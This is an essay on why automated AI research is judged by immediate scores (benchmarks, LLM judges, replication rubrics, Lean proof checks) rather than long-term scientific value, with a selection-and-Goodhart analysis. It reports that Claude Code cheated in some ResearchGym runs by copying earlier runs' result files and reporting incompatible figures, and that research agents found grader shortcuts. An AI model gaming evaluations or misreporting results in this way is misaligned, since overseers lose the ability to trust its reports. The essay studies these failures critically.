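# Why automated research is judged by immediate results, and how this misses long-term scientific value

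## How automated research is scored, and what long-term value means

Automated research is research that an AI system carries out with little or no human help. The system proposes an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiments and reports the results. Such systems are most advanced in computing and mathematics, where an experiment is often just a program and a machine can easily check the result. In medicine, biology and the social sciences, people still do much more of the work.

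Most people who build or use automated research systems judge them by a score that is available as soon as the work ends, such as a gain on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule), the number of tasks finished, or a reviewer's rating. Scientists judge each other's work more slowly. They learn what a result was worth by using it, extending it, failing to reproduce it, or forgetting about it, which can take years.

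### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by an automated research system at a research task, within a fixed budget of time, computing or money. The benchmark in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows the parts of a run clearly. The researchers started with 1,387 papers from leading AI conferences of 2025, narrowed them to 90 with a language model and some filters, and chose five by hand. The five papers cover teaching a model new categories without erasing old ones, reinforcement learning, splitting materials-science text into units a model can process, matching images to captions, and explaining predictions about time series. The researchers removed each paper's own method from its code but kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the older methods the paper had tried to improve on, which serve as baselines. The five resulting tasks contain 39 sub-tasks,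 mostly different datasets or settings for the same method.

A run then goes like this:

1. The system receives the stripped code, a description of the goal, the baselines' scores and a results table with blanks for its own method. In the materials task, for instance, it has to raise accuracy on 12 sub-tasks within 12 hours and $10 of model use.
2. It reads up on the subject. It can search the literature and the web, but the search tool stops at October 2024 and blocks 160 addresses related to the withheld papers.
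3. It settles on a hypothesis, writes the code and starts training on a single graphics processor.
4. It calls the grading script, reads the score, changes something and tries again for as long as the budget lasts.
5. The run ends when the system submits its work or the budget runs out, and the script computes the final scores on the original paper's own metrics.
6. A second AI system goes through the logs and the changed files, looking for signs of cheating.

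Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, cheated in some runs. In an early run it copied result files that it had come across in the folders of previous runs, so the team isolated the folders. In another it reported two good figures for one method, although each figure needed a configuration that ruined the other, and the team threw out that result.

Garikaparthi and colleagues report three numbers: the system's score as a fraction of the withheld method's score, the share of sub-tasks with a valid result, and the share of runs that beat the strongest baseline. Their main system ran on GPT-5, an old model by late 2026, and attempted each of the five tasks three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and one of its 15 runs beat the baseline.

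That one run, on explaining time series, also beat the withheld method. The paper uses two variants of its main measure. On the first, the run scored 0.589 against the published method's 0.463. On the second, it scored 0.525, below both the published method's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The run counts as a win because the ratio of its score to the published method's averages 1.07 across the two variants, but a researcher who cared mainly about the second would have called it a step back.

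The trajectories show much that the scores leave out. In more than 20 runs on the task of learning new categories, every method followed the same template under a different name. On the materials task, the published solution involved collecting thousands of documents to make a new dataset, while the systems always resorted to text-matching rules. Performance levelled off after about nine hours, so extra time did little. Giving the system the core idea of the withheld method did not help much either, because it often understood the idea but failed to get it working well enough to pass the baseline.

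All five papers used for comparison appeared in 2025, so a system that matched one of them had matched a method whose long-term value nobody yet knew.

### The scores available at once

An immediate metric is any score available when a run ends or within days of it. Five kinds are common.

| Immediate metric | What it measures | Who or what gives the score | Usual delay after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
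| Benchmark gain | Improvement on a fixed numerical measure, against a baseline or an expert's solution | A grading script | Seconds to hours; often available during the run as well |
| Task completion | Whether the system finished an assigned job | A test script, the person who set the job, or an AI classifier | Minutes, or whenever someone analyses the records |
| Replication rubric | How much of a published paper the system reproduced | A language model or an expert, working from a checklist | Hours to days |
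| Reviewer score | Opinion on soundness, novelty and interest | Human experts, or a model in their place | Days to months for people, minutes for a model |
| LLM judge | Quality or novelty of an idea or paper | A language model | Minutes |

Scoring methods differ by type of research task. Garikaparthi and colleagues compare 26 benchmarks, including their own. Seven use an LLM judge (a language model that rates or compares ideas or papers), including all four that test idea generation. One uses human experts. Almost all the others run code or compare its output with a known answer. Where the comparison gives a time limit for the run, it is between 30 minutes and 32 hours. None of the listed scoring methods is based on what other researchers later did with the output.

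Benchmark gain is the simplest of the five. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a better model. Each run lasted 2 to 12 hours, and an automated verifier scored the result from 0 to 1 relative to a deliberately weak starting version and an expert's solution. The best model averaged 0.739. LLM judges also assessed whether the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, took a new approach, and found that three did. The same runs therefore look strong on one immediate metric and weak on another, and both assessments were made long before anyone could have put the solutions to use.

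A replication rubric is a checklist for reproducing known work. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues had systems reproduce the results of 20 conference papers from scratch, without the original code. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, a tree of requirements that ends in small pass-or-fail items, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Weighted averages at each level of the tree combine the results into a single percentage. Before grading, the team reruns the submitted code on a fresh machine to catch numbers that the system typed in rather than computed. An LLM judge then marks every item for about $66, where a human expert would need tens of hours. When the team compared the judge with expert graders, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on F1, a combined measure of missed and mistaken passes. A full score on the rubric means that the system faithfully reproduced a contribution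 the original authors had already made.

Reviewer scores are immediate only in a loose sense. A large machine-learning conference usually takes three or four months from submission to decision. Evaluators can get scores sooner by paying experts or by using an automated reviewer, such as the one built by the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers. But even conference scores come early, since reviewers normally give them before others have had much chance to build on the work.

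Scoring task completion requires a measure of task difficulty, usually how long a person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, turned this into a single number, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes in half of attempts.

AI laboratories judge their own staff's work by the same measure. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for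 monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise could reflect both better models and better-chosen tasks. In OpenAI's September report on the same subject, an AI classifier decided whether each task succeeded, and the company left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. That method excludes research whose outcome stays unclear for a while. The November figures use an updated method.

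Whether the task was worth setting is a separate question. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interviewees, who used the agents, still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the flagship model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor.

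Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, which tracks how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of that work inside the company in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude. This 26% is a share of all the work, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

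### What long-term value is and how it shows

Long-term scientific value is what a result contributes to later knowledge and practice over years. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, holds that current evaluations are better at capturing finished workflows than scientific worth. It separates five qualities of research: novelty, validity, reliability, provenance (roughly, whether a claim can be traced back to its evidence) and impact. Impact is similar to long-term value and means that the work matters beyond the task at hand. The survey accepts usefulness to scientists, adoption by others, reusable artefacts and follow-up over a long period as evidence of impact. It treats leaderboard movement and paper acceptance as weak proxies.

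The run that won on time series produced a new combination of techniques, which Garikaparthi and colleagues describe as complementary to the withheld method. The run was scored within its budget of hours. The combination's long-term value would depend on whether and how people who work on time-series models used it afterwards.

Uptake is the later use of a result by others. It is the best evidence of value that an outsider can count, but it is an imperfect measure. Scientists sometimes cite a paper to refute it, and a careful negative result may save a dozen groups a wasted year yet receive hardly any citations. Uptake also leaves several kinds of traces, each with its own delay, which can be estimated only roughly and varies considerably between fields.

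Reuse of code and data tends to appear first. People can download a program the day it is released, and within weeks or months one can see whether they have built it into their own projects. It takes another year or two to see whether they keep using it.

Machine learning researchers post papers online before publication, so citations begin within months. They begin later in fields that wait for the journals. The yearly count usually climbs for a few years and then declines, so comparing papers requires a citation window, the number of years after publication over which citations count. The journal impact factor covers only papers from the two preceding years, and a window of five or ten years can rank the same papers differently.

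Replication varies the most in how long it takes. Errors in a proof or a program can surface almost at once. OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October 2026 and, according to The Rundown AI, withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. But scientists usually take replication to mean a fresh attempt by an independent group, with new data where the subject calls for it, and not just a check of the original argument. Such an attempt commonly takes one to several years, and for many published results nobody ever makes one.

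Adoption, where practitioners make a method part of their ordinary work, may take months for a trick that makes training cheaper. It can easily take a decade for a medical treatment, which must first pass trials and regulatory review. A result usually takes longest to redirect later research, by opening a question that others take up or persuading them to abandon a line they were following. This effect tends to become clear after five or ten years, once there are enough later papers to look back over, and even then specialists may disagree about which result made the difference.

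Researchers and developers disagree about how far a score from the end of a run can stand in for value that takes years to show. Some think quick, checkable scores should come first, because a system can improve only on feedback that arrives soon and is hard to dispute. Others see a structural mismatch that more careful scoring of the same kind would not fix, because it comes from when an evaluation takes place and what it measures. Still others think the future impact of a piece of research can be predicted to a useful degree on the day it appears, from patterns in how scientists received earlier work.

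## The view that quick, checkable scores should lead

Many people who hold this view build automated research systems or train the models inside them. They can accept that a benchmark gain is far from a lasting contribution to science, because their argument is about what a system can learn from.

### Feedback

If one experiment takes five minutes, including scoring, 12 can be run in an hour and 96 in an eight-hour night. Running them every night for five years would produce about 175,000 scored examples to learn from. If a project is instead scored by how widely its result has been used after five years, it would produce one example in that time.

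Numbers like these matter for search, in which a system tries a change and keeps it only if the score goes up. If one idea in 50 raises the score, the chance that at least one of 96 does is 1 − 0.98⁹⁶, or about 86%, so the system will probably start the next night from a better method. If the scores are noisy, it can instead try 24 ideas four times each, which halves the random error in each idea's average.

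A search for good research ideas proceeds in rounds, because a good second idea usually builds on what the first one showed. If each round takes five years to judge, ten rounds take fifty years. A laboratory could collect results faster by running 96 projects at once, but after five years all 96 results would belong to the first round.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, needs even more labels. In one common form, the model makes perhaps eight attempts at the same task and a program scores them. The training algorithm then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. A night of 96 trials gives 12 such comparisons, and a training run may need many thousands. If the reward depended on an outcome five years later, the developers would have retired the model long before they had the first comparison.

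This argument depends on each label being useful. If a five-minute score has little to do with long-term value, even 175,000 of them will train a system for the wrong task. People who favour quick scores would rather improve the score than wait five years for a better label.

### Attribution

When a run ends, its developers have the data, the score, and the code from before and after. If accuracy rose after three changes, they can run an ablation study, removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that Anthropic's research agents usually ran extensive ablations as they went, although nobody had prescribed a workflow, and so had already removed most of the parts that did nothing.

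That kind of test is impossible five years later. Suppose a system publishes a training method in 2026 and 500 papers have cited it by 2031. The method may be good. It may also have come from a famous laboratory, and well-known scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, a pattern the sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect in 1968. Or somebody else may have written convenient software that everyone installed, or a new chip may have happened to suit the method. Nobody can rerun the five years with a different name on the paper. A system that learned from those 500 citations might learn to imitate something other than the quality of the method.

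However, an ablation only identifies which change raised a particular score on a particular dataset, and that change may have no effect elsewhere.

### Shared tests and the choice of metric

The statistician David Donoho makes a historical case for this view in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He credits much of the speed of machine learning to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers share data and code that anyone can rerun, and compete on public challenges with an agreed scoring rule. A newcomer can download the best existing method, change one thing and find out, often the same day, whether it is better, without anyone having to trust them or like the idea. It's hard to say how much shared scoring contributed, since machine learning also had far more money and computing power in the years when it moved fastest.

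Quick tests are cheap as well. Wen and colleagues kept each training experiment under two hours and paid about $22 per agent-hour, or roughly $18,000 for the 800 hours of their main experiment. They chose a problem they call outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score success immediately. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on the true answers. If those two models get 60% and 80% of answers right, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

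The agents outscored the methods that the researchers had tuned by hand. From this, the team, which includes Anthropic's Jan Leike, concluded in April 2026 that the bottleneck in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They think the field needs metrics on which agents can reliably raise their scores without overfitting to the quirks of one test.

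Such a metric is fiddly to design. In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents found shortcuts despite several safeguards. The researchers kept the correct answers off the agents' machines and returned scores from a remote server. They tested on data from other sources as well as the training source. For the coding questions, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not reveal the answer.

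The team wants to automate work on well-specified problems, not all of science, so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier ones. It also hopes that a general solution to weak supervision would make it possible to automate work on problems that no script can grade, presumably because a person's unreliable opinion of the research could then serve as the weak supervisor.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to bring checkable scoring to open research in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set out beforehand what each would have to establish to succeed. About half of the projects have no single number to improve. For example, one is to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. An AI judge then checks whether the work meets the scientist's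 conditions, which is much easier than deciding whether a paper is good science.

Nine agents spent 1,943 hours writing 135 papers, and grading them took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes a paper. None of the papers met all the conditions. The scheme is quick because the scientists had already made the slow judgements. Seven of the 15 original papers dated from 2026 and had between zero and six citations, so the team relied on the scientists' word that they were worth building on. A follow-up that missed the conditions but happened to find something better would still fail.

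### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematicians have set out such conditions for centuries as conjectures. Many people try to prove a famous conjecture before someone succeeds, and by then the field has often worked out what follows from it.

A result can be recognised as important without waiting five years for citations. One example is the AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that it implies a limit on a whole range of optimisation problems: getting an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard technique provides is NP-hard, which almost certainly means impractical for large cases. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) ranks the conjecture among the biggest problems in its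 field.

The same goes for less famous problems. In 2009, Andris Ambainis and Aaronson posed a conjecture and proved that, if true, it would rule out a class of large quantum speed-ups on most inputs. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that an AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026, which also established that these speed-ups are impossible. That August, OpenAI had released solutions to ten problems, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as of substantial interest to their fields. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. Yuen, who had spent a couple of years of graduate school on work related to one of the problems, wrote of the batch in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), "I feel their importance in my bones."

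Checking whether a proof was correct used to be slow. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A proof checker removes most of that delay. Lean, the most widely used one, is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic.

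The Riemann hypothesis shows how fast this can be. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a simple formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

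Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks that afternoon. All 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC, and Lean's own kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. A separately written checker accepted the full proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes of work. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release:

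1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof does not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

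Only the first of these needs mathematical judgement, and people had made that judgement before the proof existed. The method also has a good record so far. Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted, while several without one have been.

Opinion counts for little when results can be checked. Aaronson recalls that many complexity theorists had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. The same October release settled a question about quantum circuits that Aaronson had helped pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. Reviewers who scored these claims on plausibility might well have given both low scores.

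Donoho's argument applies here too. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that formalised the prime number theorem, which is more than a century old. Part of the aim was to add intermediate results to Lean's library that later researchers can use without rechecking them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow.

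### What a correct proof leaves open

The October release contained far more than the Unique Games Conjecture. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model. About 42% came with complete Lean certificates. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. At that rate, proofs arrive much faster than anyone can read them, and a checker passes every correct proof alike.

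Leech and colleagues therefore rate significance, follow-up work and practical use separately from correctness. They report that 90 of the solved problems, a quarter of the total, appear on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though that list itself reflects the opinions of AI models. Importance varies widely even among the thousands of easily stated questions that Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine singles out the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart, as unusually deep. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about it in May 2026, and within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved on the result, early uptake that no proof checker could have predicted.

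A result's fame isn't a reliable guide to its usefulness, either. One October manuscript describes a way to multiply whole numbers of length n in fewer than n log n steps, breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new count as n times the logarithm to the power 0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. Even for numbers with a trillion digits, that formula saves less than one step in a trillion. The result may still matter a great deal if the idea behind it leads to further advances, which will take time to find out.

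Another October manuscript proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, with a looser limit on the primes. Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented, and four other manuscripts in the release cited it. Alpöge's full proof superseded it just over six weeks later, although Aaronson thinks the weaker form already had most of the consequences for number theory. Both proofs are correct, but number theorists in 2031 may be using the method of either one or of neither.

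Much will depend on whether people can understand the proofs. Aaronson wrote that when OpenAI released its results, humans appeared to have understood almost none of them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and said its citations were often irrelevant. But Moshkovitz also saw a completely new construction in it and a lot to learn. A Lean certificate doesn't guarantee the written explanation that comes with it. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the Riemann proof into ideas of their own.

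The importance of a famous problem builds up over time. Riemann made a few attempts to prove his hypothesis in 1859, then put the search aside as "dispensable for the immediate objective of my investigation". The hypothesis became central over the following 167 years, as others kept encountering it. Mathematicians can judge a result in a day because they can draw on that slow work. They would have no such work to draw on if a system posed a new question or built a theory nobody had asked for.

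### Fields where each test is slow

Biomedicine also lacks a fast way to check candidates. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts it with mathematics and program search, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A compound that blocks a protein in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and an experiment may fail because the hypothesis was wrong or because the cells were in poor condition.

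When a test is only partly informative, a hypothesis may need several rounds of testing. If a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being right, and a laboratory test comes out positive for 80% of right hypotheses and 20% of wrong ones, a positive result raises the chance to about 17%. Getting past 90% takes four independent positive results in a row. If each test takes a month, that is four months on a single hypothesis, enough time for more than 11,000 of the five-minute experiments, and the hypothesis could still be wrong.

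Quick scores can play a limited role in such a field, for instance by ranking compounds in a simulation before anyone makes them. But the simulation is a proxy for laboratory results, which are themselves a proxy for results in the clinic. In Zitnik's proposal, scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI system reviews its hypotheses as results come in and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Because so few tests are possible, a poor choice of experiment can waste months, whereas a machine-learning agent would lose five minutes on a bad run.

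## The view that the mismatch is structural

People who take this view can accept most of the case for quick scores. They object that much of what makes research valuable happens after it is scored, so more careful scoring will not capture it.

### The argument from delay

The survey *AutoResearch AI* describes a structural mismatch between impact, its closest term for long-term value, and the way automated research systems are evaluated. Impact appears slowly and accumulates as research groups build on each other's work, while evaluations mostly rely on immediate metrics. The easiest metrics to collect therefore often miss long-term value.

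Evaluators usually deal with this mismatch by asking an expert or an LLM judge how much the work matters. The survey treats both as stopgaps, because judges disagree, good presentation sways them, and nobody has a set of known outcomes to calibrate them against. It favors tracking what happens to the papers instead.

It also lists 23 instruments for evaluating automated research, mostly benchmarks, and marks which of its five qualities each one mainly covers.

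| Quality | Question | Evidence needed | Instruments that mainly cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the system behave consistently when someone reruns or disturbs it? | Repeated runs | 12 |
| Validity | Do the method and results support the conclusion? | Running the code, comparing claims with data | 9 |
| Provenance | Can a reader trace each claim to its source? | Records of sources, tools and changes | 6 |
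| Novelty | Does the work go beyond recombining what is known? | Literature searches, expert opinion | 5 |
| Impact | Does the work matter beyond the task? | Reuse and follow-up over years | 1 |

Benchmarks measure validity and reliability well because a program can often check them. The only benchmark for impact is LiveResearchBench, which tests how well a system searches the web and writes a report. Benchmarks of that type mostly assess coverage, citations and how useful the report is, so even LiveResearchBench does not measure later uptake.

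The survey warns against "authority borrowing", which means presenting a system's strength on one quality as if it implied strength on the rest. Computing is especially prone to this because running the code immediately shows whether a program works or a number went up, but not whether the result is important or holds more generally.

The argument from delay is incomplete, though, because an early measurement can still predict a later outcome. School marks, for example, help to predict how a career turns out decades later. The survey shows that hardly anyone measures impact, but it doesn't show that immediate metrics fail to track it, and how often they fail has to be established empirically.

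### A wrong measure and an early measure

A score can miss long-term value because it measures the wrong thing or because it comes too early, and people often confuse these two problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the terms measurement scientists use. Content validity is whether a test covers everything it claims to measure or only the part that is easy to measure. Predictive validity is whether the score correlates with a later outcome. A proof checker has high content validity if the aim is to measure correctness, but a correct proof may still contribute nothing to later research.

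BAISBench, a benchmark in single-cell biology, is a clear case of a wrong measure. Researchers in this field record which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. The benchmark gives an agent one of these datasets and a multiple-choice question, for example which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. A correct answer should mean that the agent analysed the data.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether it does. They chose 18 questions that a simple statistic could settle and made edited copies of the data for each. Some edits only shuffled the cells and genes, which left the evidence intact. Others removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. Others reversed it, for example by moving the gene's activity to another type of cell, so that a different answer became right. They recomputed the statistic on every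 file to confirm that each edit had worked, then ran the same agents on all the versions.

Agents built on three of Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly. They answered 83% correctly when they had only the question and some background, without any data. Zhang and Li also measured what they call evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent passes two further tests. The agent must change its answer or say that the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and it must change its answer to match when the evidence points the other way. The agents scored 41% on this measure.

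In one run, the researchers had deleted PECAM1, a standard marker of the cells that line blood vessels. The agent detected that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks.

Most of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, and agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary. So they probably weren't choosing the textbook answer over a contradictory dataset, as a biologist might. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, accuracy without data dropped from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but their prior knowledge seems to have interfered. Eighteen questions is a small sample, so the exact percentages may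 not hold for other tasks.

Reading the runs more closely did not help. LLM judges saw a condensed record of each analysis and the original answer key. Between a run that followed the reversed evidence and one that ignored it, they gave the higher score to the one that followed it only about 12% of the time. Two agents can do exactly the same thing on the original data and differ only when the data change, so graders who see only the original run cannot tell them apart, however closely they read.

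Other tests can, and they are quick. Just telling the judges to grade the use of evidence raised that 12% to more than 70%. Adding "the provided data are insufficient" to the possible answers more than halved the credit that Claude agents got for answers unsupported by evidence. Neither change fixed everything, but the researchers could test both without waiting for anyone to use the results.

Suppose an agent passes all of these tests and correctly concludes from the data that a gene marks a rare type of cell. The finding's long-term value depends on whether the marker also works in other tissues, whether a company makes a good antibody for it, and whether another group soon finds a better marker. An extra experiment could answer the first question early, but the other two depend on future work by people who may never have heard of the result.

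Similarly, even the most careful reader of OpenAI's October proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis could not have told from it that a full proof would soon supersede it.

Better tests can in principle fix a score that measures the wrong thing, but when a score comes too early to show long-term value, they can only improve the forecast. Many scores have both faults. A gain on one dataset may disappear on another, which someone could find out within a week, and it may also be on a problem that the field is about to drop.

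### How selection widens the gap

Automated research systems usually produce many candidates and keep the ones with the best scores. A weak correlation between score and scientific value matters more when the score determines which candidates are kept.

Suppose that every candidate has a score S, available at once, and a lasting value V, which becomes clear years later. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

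V = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E stands for everything about the value that the score misses. E averages zero and is independent of S, so a candidate with score s has an expected value of ρs. If the correlation is 0.3, a candidate one standard deviation above average in score is, on average, 0.3 above average in value.

Now take the highest-scoring of n candidates. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution:

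(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and about 3.85 for 10,000. Multiplying by 0.3 gives the winner's expected value, which is 0.75 with 100 candidates and 1.16 with 10,000.

Searching a hundred times as many candidates adds 1.35 standard deviations to the winner's score but only 0.4 to its value, so the gap between the two grows from 1.75 to about 2.7. The extra search does help, since a candidate with a value of 1.16 is better than about 88% of the others, but the winner still has roughly a one in nine chance of being worse than average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the average for the best of five draws as 1.16 too, so someone who could see lasting value directly would do as well with five candidates as someone choosing by score would with 10,000.

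The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. For a rough comparison, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They then had LLM judges rate hypotheses on the same scale. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any of the qualities. Expert opinion is itself a proxy for lasting value, so an LLM judge's correlation with lasting value could well be lower.

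The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent, but ideas from AI systems often resemble each other. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 models published papers and asked for new hypotheses extending them. For the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. A pool of 10,000 such candidates may therefore behave like a much smaller one, with a smaller gain in both score and value.

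A more worrying assumption is that the link between score and value is equally strong at every level. If value instead rises with score as before up to 2.5 and then levels off, the best of 100 gains about 0.70 in value and the best of 10,000 about 0.75, so the extra 9,900 candidates add almost nothing. If value falls beyond 2.5 as fast as it rose before, the best of 10,000 gains only about 0.34, roughly half as much as the best of 100.

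A flaw in the grader could cause this. Suppose that one candidate in 5,000 happens to exploit a bug that gives it the top score, so it wins without any real improvement. The chance that a batch contains such a candidate is about 2% for a batch of 100 and about 86% for a batch of 10,000.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out when this happens in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the score as the true goal plus an error, and find that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but very slowly. For example, an overall correlation of 0.3 drops to about 0.1 within the top 1%. The score then helps to find the top candidates but is little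 use for choosing among them. The expected value of the goal still rises with the score, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this the benign case.

Selecting by score can do harm when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors have a power-law tail that is heavier than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top scorers, and selecting only the highest scores gives worse results. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for such cases, even a correlation of 0.9 is not enough to justify selecting fewer than the top 49%.

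But lasting value probably has a heavy tail too, since a few results matter far more than the rest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* notes that when both tails are heavy, how useful the score is depends on how they compare. Picking the top scores might work better than the normal model suggests in a field with occasional huge breakthroughs and a grader that is hard to fool, but it would work worse where graders have bugs and real advances are all small. Waiting for a slower metric doesn't remove the problem either, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the number of citations as their example of a poor proxy for being a good scientist.

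### What a fixed metric cannot credit

The calculation treats every candidate as an attempt at the same problem, but some of the most valuable contributions change the problem or fall outside it.

New questions are the clearest example. Bisht and colleagues discuss the search for solid electrolytes, which would replace the liquid in a battery. An AI system can propose materials with almost any property users ask for, but scientists have to decide whether the main obstacle is ion conductivity, stability where the material meets the electrodes, or ease of manufacture. A system scored on conductivity gets no credit for finding out that conductivity was the wrong property to work on. Even AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that people had stated fifty years earlier, and they could score its solutions unambiguously.

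Research questions often start from a result that contradicts expectations. If a material performs far worse in the laboratory than in a simulation, a system rewarded for agreement between the two might discard the result, although the discrepancy could reveal a fault in the simulation. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that the theory of crystals ruled out. A metric based on agreement with theory would have counted the pattern as an error. Other scientists were hostile for years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

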